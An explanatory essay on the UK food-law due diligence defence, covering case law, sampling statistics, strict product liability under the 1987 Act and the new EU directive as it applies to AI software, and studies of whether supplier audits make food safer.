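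CMS's *Walkers Snack Foods Limited v Coventry City Council*, a law firm's summary of the 1998 judgment, explains why the Divisional Court disagreed. An official code of practice told inspectors to consider whether a due diligence defence would succeed before deciding to prosecute, and they could not do that without seeing the records. The ruling probably helps careful companies as well as inspectors, since good records may persuade a council to drop the case. It also prevents companies with poor records from withholding them until the trial and then producing only the best pages.

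### How many goods must a company test?

Oxfordshire County Council reports that in *Bibby-Cheshire v Golden Wonder* (1972), a case about underweight crisps, the court accepted a system of random checks. The company filled 20 million bags a week. Its machines were the best available, but no machine could guarantee that every bag was full, and weighing each one was economically impossible. The company therefore used an efficient system of random checks to make sure that no machine kept producing light bags.

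The checks worked because they tested the machines. If a machine slips out of adjustment and half its bags come out underweight, five bags taken from it at random will all pass only about 3% of the time, so a few checks catch the fault quickly, however many bags the factory makes.

In *Sherratt v Geralds The American Jewellers* (1970), a shop sold a "waterproof" watch that filled with water after an hour in a bowl. The shop had relied on the wholesaler's reputation and experience. The court rejected the defence because the shop had not tested a watch in a glass of water, which would have cost almost nothing.

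Importers of bulk goods have had the most trouble. Raysun, a large importer, brought in crayons from Hong Kong that were labelled "poisonless" but broke the safety rules. Each yearly batch held between 84,000 and 120,000 packets, and the company had one packet analysed. It had also told the manufacturer to report test results only if they were bad, and it received no reports. In *Rotherham MBC v Raysun* (1988), the court found neither precaution adequate. The lack of reports might have meant that every test was clean or that no tests had been done.

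P & M Supplies imported toys from China with eyes that came off. A director had visited the factory to check its methods, and the company did some testing in Britain, but it had inspected 114 toys and tested 18 from a batch of 80,000. In *P & M Supplies (Essex) Ltd v Devon County Council* (1991), the court held that the company had to prove its sampling was statistically adequate and had not done so.

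A little arithmetic shows how weak 18 tests are. Suppose that 5% of the toys, or 4,000 of them, had loose eyes. Each test of a randomly chosen toy would pass with probability 0.95, so the chance that all 18 passed would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 18 times:

0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40

About 40% of the time, the company would have found nothing wrong with a batch containing 4,000 dangerous toys. If 1% of toys are faulty, a company needs to test 299 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, because the chance of finding no faulty toys in n tests is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299.

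| Share of toys that are faulty | Faulty toys in a batch of 80,000 | Chance that 18 tests all pass | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 15% | 29 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 800 | 83% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 98% | About 3,000 |

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the fault rate. The figures assume that the company picks toys at random and that the test never misses a fault. If the factory chose the samples, or if they all came from one carton, 18 clean tests would prove even less.

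The problem was the small number of tests, 18, rather than the small fraction of the 80,000 toys that they covered. Eighteen tests on a batch of 800 toys would miss a 5% fault rate about 39% of the time, nearly as often as on a batch of 80,000. A bigger batch does mean that more children get a faulty toy, and it makes further tests more affordable for the company. Even if every test destroyed the toy, 299 tests would use up less than 0.4% of the 80,000.

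How much testing is adequate still depends on the fault rate that the company is prepared to miss, which someone has to choose. A rate of 1% might be tolerable for crooked stitching but is hard to defend for parts that a small child could swallow. A company that never chose a figure will struggle to persuade a court that it tested enough.

The 114 inspections would help only if looking at a toy revealed the fault, and an eye that comes off when a child pulls it may look secure. By comparison, 114 tests that reliably detected the fault would miss a 5% fault rate less than 1% of the time.

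### Relying on someone else's word

Most of the failed defences in Oxfordshire County Council's guide involve a supplier's assurance. In *Taylor v Lawrence Fraser* (1977), a wholesaler sold toys whose paint contained too much lead. The manufacturers had promised in writing that the toys complied with the regulations, and the wholesaler had invited the local trading standards officers to take samples at any time. The Divisional Court pointed out that the wholesaler could have had the paint analysed and could not pass its own responsibility to the council.

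*Riley v Webb* (1987) concerned a wholesaler with a small staff and a great many products, including stationery sets that broke the pencil safety rules. It had dealt with the supplier for 15 years, and its order forms said all goods should meet any relevant legal requirements. The wholesaler argued that random sampling would be unreasonable for a firm of its kind. The court did not insist on sampling, but said the wholesaler could have obtained a specific statement about the goods or named the regulations in the contract.

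Boots lost in *Garrett v Boots* (1980) even though it had told its pencil suppliers about the regulations and made compliance a condition of the contract. The pencils contained too much heavy metal, and Boots could have taken random samples but had not. The Divisional Court said that what was reasonable for Boots might not be reasonable for a small village shop.

The court added that sampling might or might not have found the bad pencils. Boots's defence still failed, because leaving out a reasonable precaution was enough to defeat it. The prosecutor did not have to show that sampling would have prevented the offence, which makes the defence harder to establish than it first looks.

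A certificate from a testing body is better than a supplier's promise, but it has to cover what the law requires. The company in *Balding v Lew Ways* (1995) sold a toy tricycle with a protruding part that could injure a child. It had a test report showing that the tricycle met the relevant British and European standard. The court rejected the defence because a product can meet a published standard and still break the law, and the company had not asked whether the tricycle met the safety requirements in the regulations.

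This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the case of the garage that succeeded by following a code of practice. One difference may be that the garage's code set out how salesmen should behave and the garage trained them in it, whereas the tricycle company relied on the standard instead of asking about the law. Neither case establishes that complying with a code or standard is enough by itself. British food law has no equivalent of the New South Wales rule on documented schemes.

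In The Caterer's *Due diligence*, a solicitor concludes that a food company should not rely on a supplier's blanket assurances and should have some evidence that it has tested the supplier's quality system. A supermarket can still rely on its supplier without analysing every pie if it has audited the factory, seen the factory's laboratory results and sent a few pies to its own laboratory to see whether the results agree.

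### Size, expertise and danger

In *Nattrass*, Lord Diplock said that the precautions a court can expect depend on the nature of the business and "the gravity of the injury which it is sought to prevent". Washing powder at the wrong price is a minor matter, so Tesco's system, with its falsified record book, might not have satisfied a court if the product had been knives or food for people with allergies. The High Court told judges in the Croydon case to weigh public concern about knife crime against the size and nature of the shop.

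A company's size affects which precautions courts accept, as the contrast between Boots and the small wholesaler shows. A bigger company buys more, so each test costs it less per item sold, and it usually has staff who know how to test. Small businesses must still take precautions and carry them out properly. The Croydon shop would not have needed much money to laminate a sign, move the utility knives behind the counter and check the refusals book. The director worried that moving the knives would cut sales, but this did not persuade the High Court that the shop's precautions were good enough.

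The solicitor in The Caterer adds that large companies normally need more detailed systems, and that written records should show directors helped review them. This follows from the *Nattrass* ruling, because if a company's diligence is that of the people who run it, evidence about an excellent shop manager proves little about the company. David Young, a lawyer who defends food companies, concluded in 2016 that the defence had proved "a high hurdle to navigate in practice" (Young, in *Food safety*).

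Courts may expect greater precautions from a trader who knows little about the goods. In *Sutton LBC v Perry Sanger* (1971), a firm of dog dealers sold a cross-breed as a Sheltie. It had relied on the supplier's description, an unsigned pedigree and a visit to a vet, whom it could have asked about the breed but did not. The Divisional Court held that the dealers needed to take greater precautions because they were not experts in Shelties.

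## Does the defence protect a food business from paying its victims?

No. A food business that proves due diligence escapes conviction, but a customer who fell ill can still sue it. Part I of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable for the injury it causes, so a victim can win compensation without showing that the producer was careless.

The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* contains rules on both punishment and compensation. Section 39, the due diligence defence for sellers of dangerous goods, applies only in proceedings "for an offence". Section 4 lists the defences to a civil claim, and reasonable care is not among them. Parliament had little choice about leaving it out, because section 4 is in Part I, which implemented a 1985 European directive that did not allow it.

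### One contaminated meal, two cases

Suppose a factory makes chilled chicken curries, and a few packs contain salmonella. A customer eats one, spends a week in hospital and loses a month's pay. The factory had a good system. It audited its chicken supplier, logged the temperature of every batch, sent samples to a laboratory and trained its staff to keep raw meat away from cooked food. Supervisors checked that they did. But one night a worker ignored the rule and hid the mistake.

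The council prosecutes the factory for putting unsafe food on the market. The half-eaten pack proves the breach beyond reasonable doubt. The factory gives notice that it blames the worker, then produces its logs, audits and training records. The magistrates decide that the factory probably took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, so they acquit it.

The customer then sues. She has to prove that the curry was defective and that it made her ill. Under the 1987 Act a product is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect", and nobody expects salmonella in a cooked meal. The half-eaten pack and a hospital test showing the same strain are enough to prove her case. The factory's records don't help it, because none of the defences listed in the Act depends on how careful it was. It has to pay for her pain and her lost wages.

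| | Prosecution | Compensation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The council | The customer |
| What that side must prove | The factory put unsafe food on the market | The curry was defective and caused the illness |
| How sure the court must be | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Does proof of all reasonable precautions defeat the case? | Yes | No |
| Result | Acquittal | The factory pays |

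A business can also be fined when nobody has an injury to claim for. Tesco paid its record fine in Birmingham over food that had made nobody ill.

Careful records can still help a business in a civil claim, but only as evidence of what happened. The 1987 Act excuses a producer that shows the defect was not in the product when it was supplied. If every sample from the batch was clean and no other customer fell ill, a court might conclude that the salmonella came from the customer's own kitchen. She also has to prove which meal made her ill. Salmonella can take several days to cause symptoms, so she might well lose without the half-eaten pack.

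The businesses that must pay are largely those for which the food defence is hardest to prove. They are the producer, the company that imported the product into the United Kingdom, and any company that presents itself as the producer by putting its own name on the packet. A shop selling another firm's curry is liable under Part I only if the victim asks who produced, branded or imported it and the shop identifies neither that firm nor its own supplier. If several businesses are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and no contract or notice can take away that right. According to the trading guidance site Business Companion, the victim need not have bought the product, so a dinner guest can claim too. The buyer can also sue the shop for breach of contract, and taking care is no defence to that claim either.

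### The development risks defence

The nearest civil counterpart to due diligence is the development risks defence, which excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces it to thalidomide, a drug that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. A 1976 draft of the European product liability directive made producers pay even for defects that science could not yet detect. The European Parliament proposed excusing them in 1979, and the final version of 1985 did so but let each country remove the defence.

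The British version depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission thought this too lenient and took Britain to the European Court of Justice. The court dismissed the case in 1997, but it held that the test was objective. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the particular producer knew, so a small factory cannot use the defence just because it never read the research.

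English judges have kept the defence narrow. In 2001 the High Court rejected it in a claim by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For part of the period no test could identify infected bags, but Mr Justice Burton held that this was no excuse because the blood service already knew that some bags were infected. On this reading the defence covers only kinds of defect that nobody knows about. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, attributes the courts' caution to concern that the defence would weaken consumer protection.

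The curry factory could not use the defence, since everyone in the trade knows that raw chicken may carry salmonella. Smedleys could not have used it either, despite its care, if the caterpillar in its peas had made someone ill. By the same reasoning, it would not help an AI developer to show that it could not have predicted which answer would be false, because developers know that language models sometimes invent facts.

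Due diligence depends on what the defendant did, while the development risks defence depends on what anyone could have found out. A careful company whose product has a discoverable defect may therefore have only the first defence, and a careless company can have only the second. For example, if a drinks firm uses a new sweetener without testing it, and the sweetener causes an illness that no test of the time could have revealed, the firm might escape the civil claim. It might still fail to prove due diligence because, like Boots with its pencils, it had left out a reasonable precaution.

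### Software and AI under the revised EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that first go on the EU market or into use from 9 December 2026. Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not. The 1987 Act still defines a product as "any goods or electricity", so it is unclear whether standalone software counts.

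The new directive ends that doubt in the EU by including software in its definition of a product. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small software firms, that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if the supplier develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's free model would be exempt, but an open-weight model that a company gives away as part of its business probably would not be.

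The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used for work. They do not cover purely financial loss. If an AI agent sends a customer's rent to a fraudster, or a lease-drafting tool costs a tenant money, the victim has to rely on contract or negligence law.

Where the directive does apply, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving one of a few listed facts, such as that it never put the product on the market or that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. Reasonable care is again not on the list. The development risks defence remains, but the relevant knowledge now includes anything discovered while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can send updates still has control.

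Suppose a company releases an AI app in 2027 that sets the dose on insulin pumps. A paper published in 2028 shows that a common sensor fault makes the app give too much. The company could send out a correction but does not, and in 2029 a patient collapses. Under the old rules, the company could argue that nobody knew of the fault in 2027. Under the new rules, the 2028 paper should defeat that argument, although the directive joins the time of release and the period of control with "or", which leaves a little room to argue about which date counts. The company also cannot escape liability by claiming that the defect appeared only after the sale, because the directive removes that defence for defects caused by software or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control.

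A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control of the model for as long as it offers it. A developer may have much less control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If another company substantially modifies such a copy and markets it, that company can itself become liable as a manufacturer.

### Proving the defect

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives her several rebuttable presumptions, which the court accepts as true until the company disproves them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, for instance with the pump's dose history and her hospital notes, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the app was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety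 rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the app was defective and an overdose is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link.

Another presumption is particularly useful against AI companies. If the technology is so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions by showing that the app was safe or did not cause the collapse. Its test records may help it do so, but showing that its engineers were careful is not enough.

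### Which countries have adopted the directive?

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, so at least four of the 27 have finished. Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill on 4 December. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while.

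Countries can still exclude the development risks defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine that are keeping it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland's draft excludes it, as Finnish law already did. Among the nine, Hungary limits the defence for medicines that patients take as instructed, and Germany denies it for genetically engineered products.

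Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the old directive, and Spain excluded it for medicines and food. Neither had published a draft law to implement the new directive by late summer. Any country that wants to keep an existing exclusion must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific kinds of product. A government could try to introduce such an exclusion for AI, as Spain did for food.

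Writing about the 2022 proposal for the directive, Izquierdo Grau argues that the defence should be dropped for AI or read very restrictively, because a producer could otherwise blame every accident on the AI's unpredictable behaviour. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to keep it. The objective test and the longer period of control partly address Izquierdo Grau's concern, but courts have not yet applied the new wording to AI.

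### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

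*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were still divided in October 2026 about reviving such rules. A Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is imperfect because the product liability directive already covers exploding chargers and AI systems that injure people. The withdrawal mainly affects people with other kinds of loss, such as the customer whose rent went to a fraudster. They still have to prove fault under national law, with no special help for AI cases.

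### What copying food law would mean for AI

A country that copied food law faithfully would give AI companies a due diligence defence against fines and other penalties, but not against victims' strict liability claims. Extending the defence to those claims would go further than food law, which denies it to the curry factory even when the factory has done everything a court could ask.

Food businesses can usually afford to compensate their victims because they spread the cost over many sales. Suppose a factory sells a million curries a year and, despite excellent precautions, one in 100,000 makes somebody ill. If the ten victims recover £5,000 each, the total is £50,000, or 5p a curry. If due diligence were a defence to their claims, the factory would save 5p a curry and each victim would bear a £5,000 loss. An AI company could spread the cost of ordinary accidents in the same way, but probably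 not that of a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

Such a defence could help or harm victims, depending on the law it replaces. It would take compensation away from victims who already have strict liability, such as the insulin patient under the EU directive. Victims who now have to prove negligence, such as the customer with the stolen rent, would be better off under strict liability with a due diligence defence, because the company would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Bills on AI compensation, including those before the US Congress, may therefore be more lenient to companies than food law but stricter than the law they replace.

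## Have such defences made businesses more careful?

Due diligence defences have probably made large food companies more careful, but the evidence does not show by how much. After Parliament created the due diligence defence in 1990, British supermarkets built elaborate systems for checking their suppliers, and people in the trade gave the defence as one reason. Food scares and the growth of supermarkets' own brands also encouraged such checks during the same years, and none of the main studies separates the effects of the three.

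### How supermarkets came to audit their suppliers

To use the defence, a supermarket that sells food under its own name has to prove that it made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on someone else's. Henson and Northen (1998) describe in *Economic determinants of food safety controls in supply of retailer own-branded products* how own-brand food gave the big British chains a commercial advantage but exposed them to more risk if a product failed. The chains therefore set up complex and very costly controls over the factories that made the food, and encouraged independent agencies to do some of the checking to reduce the cost.

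If a pie factory supplies five supermarkets and each sends its own inspector, the five inspections check mostly the same things. One independent audit can serve all five supermarkets if they agree on what the auditor should look for. Just Food's *UK new edition of BRC food standard* explains that many retailers inspected separately until their trade body, the British Retail Consortium (BRC), developed a common technical standard. Own brands then made up more than half of all food sold in the UK.

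BRCGS, which now runs the standard, traces it to 1996 and says it was first published in 1998. Its *Brand Owners* presents the standard as a way to help retailers produce safe food of consistent quality, which would help them mount a due diligence defence if the authorities prosecuted them. More than 28,000 suppliers in over 130 countries now hold a certificate, and many retailers will not buy from a supplier without one.

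The checks also reached farms. UK farm assurance schemes inspect farms against published rules and let those that pass use the scheme's label. According to Fearne and Garcia Martinez (2005), writing in the magazine *Choices*, supermarkets trying to meet the due diligence requirements of the 1990 Act were the main force behind these schemes. By 2002 the basic schemes covered over 85% of British production of milk, eggs, chicken, pork and arable crops, and over 65% of beef, lamb, fruit and vegetables. Fearne and Garcia Martinez doubted the value of schemes that did little more than repeat the law, although even those could help if they got more farmers to comply with it.

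So the defence seems to have changed what large companies did. But these accounts describe checks, and more checking does not always make food safer.

### The defence, food scares or brand reputation?

Studies of the period differ on how much the defence mattered. *Public and private incentives to adopt enhanced food safety controls* calls the 1990 Act a major factor in the first private standards, citing Henson and Northen. But Henson and Northen start from the risk that an own-brand product will fail, which can lead to prosecution and also drive away customers who have seen the supermarket's name on the packet.

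Loader and Hobbs (1999), in *Strategic responses to food safety legislation*, concluded that new food safety laws often force companies to act very quickly, and that well-managed firms can turn these laws into a commercial opportunity. This makes it plausible that the 1990 Act had an effect, but the paper is about company strategy and does not show whether fewer people fell ill.

The best evidence for a rival explanation comes from a comparison of the UK, Canada and Australia. Hobbs, Fearne and colleagues (2002), in *Incentive structures for food safety and quality assurance*, found that the UK's incentives came mainly from managing crises and winning back consumers after several well-known food scares. Canada and Australia had a different experience of scares, and their policies concentrated on managing risk and protecting trade. Closer partnerships between businesses in the beef supply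 chain developed in the UK and Australia but were less evident in Canada.

Canada had allowed a defence of reasonable care for regulatory offences since 1978, so the Canadian result suggests that such a defence does not by itself produce close supply chains. This is weak evidence, because beef partnerships are only one kind of precaution and the three countries differ in many other ways.

The dates are also inconclusive. The BRC started work on its standard in 1996, six years after the Act and the same year the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. Even in 1991, Wheelock saw the defence as part of a wider trend towards own-label products and new quality management systems.

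The explanations are hard to tell apart because both would lead supermarkets to check suppliers of their own brands more closely than suppliers of other brands. The defence demands most from a supermarket when it sells under its own name, which is also when it has most to lose from bad publicity. The Act also applied throughout Great Britain at once, so there was no similar region without the defence for comparison.

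The United States has no defence like Britain's for food companies, but more than half of American poultry plants held a certificate under the BRC standard or a similar one in 2023–24, according to *Signaling Food Safety*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (Lim, Zheng and Ollinger, 2026). The report cites a survey in which food producers gave customer demand as their main reason for seeking certification. So private audits can spread widely without the British defence, even if the defence helped to start them in Britain.

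Prosecution may also have been too rare to explain much about how businesses behaved. British food inspectors have mostly preferred advising and persuading businesses to taking them to court, and fines used to be small. Young, the lawyer who found the defence hard to use, remembers magistrates in the 1990s fining a supermarket a few hundred pounds for mouldy cheese. Avoiding such a small fine hardly justifies an expensive audit system, though a conviction also brings bad publicity.

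New sentencing guidelines took effect in February 2016, and Young thought that fines had at least tripled within six months. If the defence affects how careful companies are, they should have taken more care after that date, because a successful defence now saved them more money. But he saw other pressures too. Councils were publishing hygiene ratings for restaurants, which seemed to make businesses compete over them, and social media spread bad news so fast that it was safer to do more than the law required.

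Damage to a company's reputation could cost it far more than a fine. *Food supply chains* (2019), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that the 2013 horsemeat scandal cost companies millions in turnover and share value. Before the Tesco case in Birmingham, the record fine for a food safety offence was only about £1.5 million.

### Do audited businesses produce safer food?

The most encouraging British figures concern eggs. Recorded salmonella poisoning cases in the UK rose by about 170% between 1981 and 1991, and government advisers traced much of the rise to a strain that infects hens. In 1993 the egg industry launched the Lion code, a set of safety rules for producers, and in 1998 it added a major vaccination programme. All the major retailers came to insist on Lion eggs. *Choices* reports that surveys found salmonella in one in 100 boxes of six eggs in 1995–96 and in one in 290 in 2003.

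Vaccination and the industry's other controls probably caused much of this, and the Food Standards Agency thought so too. The due diligence defence's contribution is less clear. Producers started the code to restore consumer confidence after the scare, although supermarkets worried about prosecution had an extra reason to demand it.

American researchers have better data, because government inspectors regularly test raw poultry for bacteria. Lim and colleagues compared certified and uncertified products from 592 plants, using 13,837 tests for salmonella and 7,519 for campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, from October 2023 to March 2024. After allowing for plant size and product type, they found that certified products were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to test positive for salmonella, a large gap given the average rate of 8.4%.

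For campylobacter, the two most common certificates made no significant difference. A third certificate was associated with a much lower rate, but only two plants held it, and they supplied only 22 of the samples. The results may be uneven partly because the benchmark behind all three certificates requires a plant to have procedures for controlling bacteria but sets no limit for bacteria on the finished product.

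The comparison cannot show that certification made the plants cleaner, because clean plants may be more likely to apply for a certificate. Lim and colleagues say that testing this would require data from the same plants before and after certification. They also point out that the biggest falls in salmonella came before certificates were widespread. The share of whole chickens testing positive dropped from 16.3% in 2005 to 3.5% in the year to April 2025, with a sharp fall after the government decided to publish how well each plant did.

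Publishing the results did little for the worst plants, but certification may do more for them. A related study, *A course correction* (Lim, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that certified plants had a 3.2% lower rate of positive salmonella tests overall, and a 9.5% lower rate among the quarter of plants with the worst records. The difference was not significant among the half with better records.

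In *Essays on Food Safety Economics*, Wang (2023) followed American meat and poultry plants through their first private audit and measured how often they failed routine hygiene checks by government inspectors, who visit regardless of private audits. Plants that chose a certificate called Safe Quality Food (SQF) failed 1.43% of these checks in the month before the audit. Five months after it, their failure rate had fallen by 0.66 percentage points, or nearly half. The improvement was statistically significant at the usual level only in that month, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

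American plants that chose the BRC standard, which British retailers designed partly with the due diligence defence in mind, showed no measurable improvement in hygiene. Wang suggests that BRC gives top grades more easily, so some plants may have used it to advertise their existing hygiene standards. The two groups also contained different kinds of plant, and Wang could not rule out that this explained the gap between them.

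Better audit grades were associated with better hygiene in the inspectors' records, but not with significantly better results in tests for bacteria. This conflicts less with Lim and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because Wang compared higher and lower grades among certified plants, while Lim and colleagues compared certified plants with the rest. Buyers may therefore learn something about bacteria from whether a plant is certified, even if the difference between an A and a B is uninformative.

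Wang also looked for plants that improved their hygiene for an audit and then relaxed. BRC plants' pass rate on hygiene checks was 0.14 percentage points lower five months before a repeat audit than in the month before it. The difference was small and did not hold in every version of the analysis.

In the same work, Wang found no statistically significant change in hygiene at plants after someone sued them over unsafe food. Government inspectors also did fewer checks of the kind at issue in the lawsuit. These results do not show that a defence to compensation claims would do little harm to safety, because the threat of being sued may keep all plants careful, and studying what happens after a lawsuit would not measure that effect.

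### A score of 96% before a deadly outbreak

In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96% and a "superior" rating. Within weeks, investigators linked its cantaloupes to an outbreak of the bacterium listeria. The outbreak infected 147 people in 28 states and killed 33 of them, according to CBS News' *33 Listeria Deaths Is Final Tally Tied To Jensen Farms*.

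The auditor had seen some of the problems. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012), which summarises a congressional investigation, records that he noted major deficiencies, including no hot water where workers washed their hands, and also that the farm put nothing in its washing water to kill bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later considered the untreated water a probable cause of the contamination. Thirteen of the 39 samples its staff took at the farm that September contained listeria.

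The other probable cause was the packing equipment, which had previously been used to wash potatoes and was hard to clean. After an audit in 2010, the president of the auditing firm had suggested replacing the old cooling machine, and the farm bought the potato equipment partly on his advice. The farm was also paying for the audits, an arrangement that an FDA official called "an inherent conflict of interest" (WRVO, 2012).

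The farm scored 96% despite its untreated water because the auditors checked it against the ordinary practice of the industry. They deducted points for breaches of FDA regulations but ignored FDA guidance, and the FDA had only draft guidance on processing melons. "Guidelines are opinions . . . regulations are law," the firm's president told the investigators. The head of the company that had subcontracted the work to his firm said its job was to check compliance with existing industry standards, not to improve them.

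A total score also does not show which points a business lost. If an audit has 100 questions worth one point each, a melon farm that fails only the question about killing bacteria in the water scores 99%. The British defence does not allow this kind of averaging. A supermarket that bought melons because of the 96% score would have a poor defence if it had never read the list of deficiencies, or had read it and done nothing.

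As with Jensen Farms, private auditors gave high ratings to an American peanut processor and an egg producer shortly before outbreaks in 2009 and 2010. Wang describes a similar case from 2019, when investigators traced some of the meat in a salmonella outbreak to a Californian beef company that had held A or AA grades since 2013.

Cases like these show that a company can get a high grade despite very dangerous practices that the auditor has seen and written down. They cannot show that audits are useless, because so many companies are certified that some would cause outbreaks even if audits reduced the risk. Suppose that one uncertified factory in 5,000 causes an outbreak each year and that certification halves the risk. The 28,000 suppliers on the BRC scheme would still cause about three outbreaks a year, and reporters would find that each supplier had a good audit grade.

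Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third Party Food Safety Audits* (2014) argues that audits at the time served more to limit the buyer's legal liability than to protect health, although it accepts that following the standards undoubtedly makes illness less likely. A due diligence defence could encourage the same use of audits if courts accepted certificates without examining the basis for them, but British courts have generally not done so.

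The outbreak did lead to better checks. Many large retailers began testing melons for bacteria, and stores said they would require auditors to take samples inside the buildings they audited. These tests would probably have caught the contamination at Jensen Farms, where a third of the FDA's samples were positive.

### Horsemeat and the announced audit

In January 2013 Irish food safety officials reported finding horse DNA in beef burgers sold in British and Irish supermarkets. Over the following weeks, more products were found to contain horse. The mislabelling mostly defrauded customers rather than endangering them, and the meat had passed through a supply chain that the supermarkets had spent two decades learning to audit.

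The government asked Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, to review the food supply. His final report, *Elliott review into the integrity and assurance of food supply networks* (Elliott, 2014), led to measures listed in Hansard (2014), including unannounced audits by the industry, more consistent laboratory tests of whether food is what it is sold as, protection for whistleblowers and a new unit to investigate food crime. According to The Grocer, Elliott wanted unannounced audits to be the norm, and Asda had already switched to them for its BRC suppliers.

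Years earlier, a technical director at one auditing company had told Lyddon, writing in the trade press, that its audit involved a single day on site, which was not necessarily enough to find every problem. He called auditing "only ever a sampling exercise" and advised companies to treat it as one part of a due diligence defence.

An announced audit may still work well against carelessness. A factory with dirty drains or missing temperature records will have trouble fixing everything in the fortnight before a visit, and it may keep up some of the improvement. But a factory that mixes horsemeat into its beef can keep the horsemeat out of the building for a day and show the auditor perfect invoices for beef. Catching this kind of fraud takes an unannounced visit or a test of the meat.

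The BRC scheme now requires at least one unannounced audit every three years. That is a modest rule, because a factory audited every year can still know the dates of two out of three audits in advance.

For a business relying on the due diligence defence, a certificate is good evidence that a supplier had a system on the day of the audit. It is much weaker evidence that the supplier used the system for the rest of the year, and hardly any evidence that the supplier was honest.

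### Small firms

Almost all of this evidence concerns large companies and the factories that supply them. Small firms may not react to the defence at all, because many of their owners do not know what the law requires. *Choices* describes a 2004 British study by Yapp and Fairman in which 62% of proprietors of small and medium-sized food businesses lacked knowledge throughout the compliance process. Owners often misread general written advice. Specific teaching about food safety improved conditions the most, though the threat of formal enforcement was still necessary as a last resort.

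A due diligence defence protects careful owners, but it will not make a café owner take more care if they have never heard of the rule about allergens. A visit from a council officer who explains how to clean a blender is likely to help such a business more than the defence does.

Audits are also relatively expensive for small firms. If an audit and its paperwork cost £2,000 a year, a factory making ten million pies would pay a fiftieth of a penny per pie, and one making 100,000 would pay 2p. Lim and colleagues found that only about a tenth of the samples from very small American poultry plants came from certified plants, compared with slightly more than half for small plants. Yet the difference in bacteria levels between certified and uncertified products was clearest among the smaller plants, at least for whole chickens. The firms that might gain most from an audit may therefore be the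 least likely to have one, although the smaller plants that pay for audits are probably unusual.

### Bribery, fraud and cybersecurity

Lawmakers have used similar defences outside food law. These defences differ mainly in whether a company has to take precautions to earn the protection. All the laws in the table below except the last require precautions.

| Law | What the company must show | What it escapes |
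|---|---|---|
| Food Safety Act 1990, section 21 | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence | Conviction |
| Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Adequate procedures to prevent bribery | Conviction |
| Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none | Conviction |
| Ohio Data Protection Act 2018 | A written security programme that follows a recognised framework | Some claims for compensation after a data breach |
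| General Aviation Revitalization Act 1994 | That the aircraft or part is at least 18 years old | Most claims for compensation after a crash |

Before the UK's Bribery Act came into force in 2011, prosecutors of a company usually had to show that somebody senior enough to count as the company was involved in the bribery. The same rule had helped Tesco in the washing powder case. The Act made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people who work on its behalf, even if nobody senior was involved, and gave companies a defence if they had adequate procedures to prevent it.

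Parliament introduced the offence and the defence together, so a change in companies' behaviour after 2011 would not show what the defence contributed. Companies that wrote anti-bribery policies and trained their staff were responding to both the new risk of conviction and the new defence. Bribery is also secret, so known cases may rise simply because companies look harder for them.

The Bribery Act introduced the defence alongside a liability that had barely existed before, so companies had more reason to be careful than they had in 2010. Adding the same defence to an existing strict liability rule would reduce a company's legal risk, so its effect on care could be quite different.

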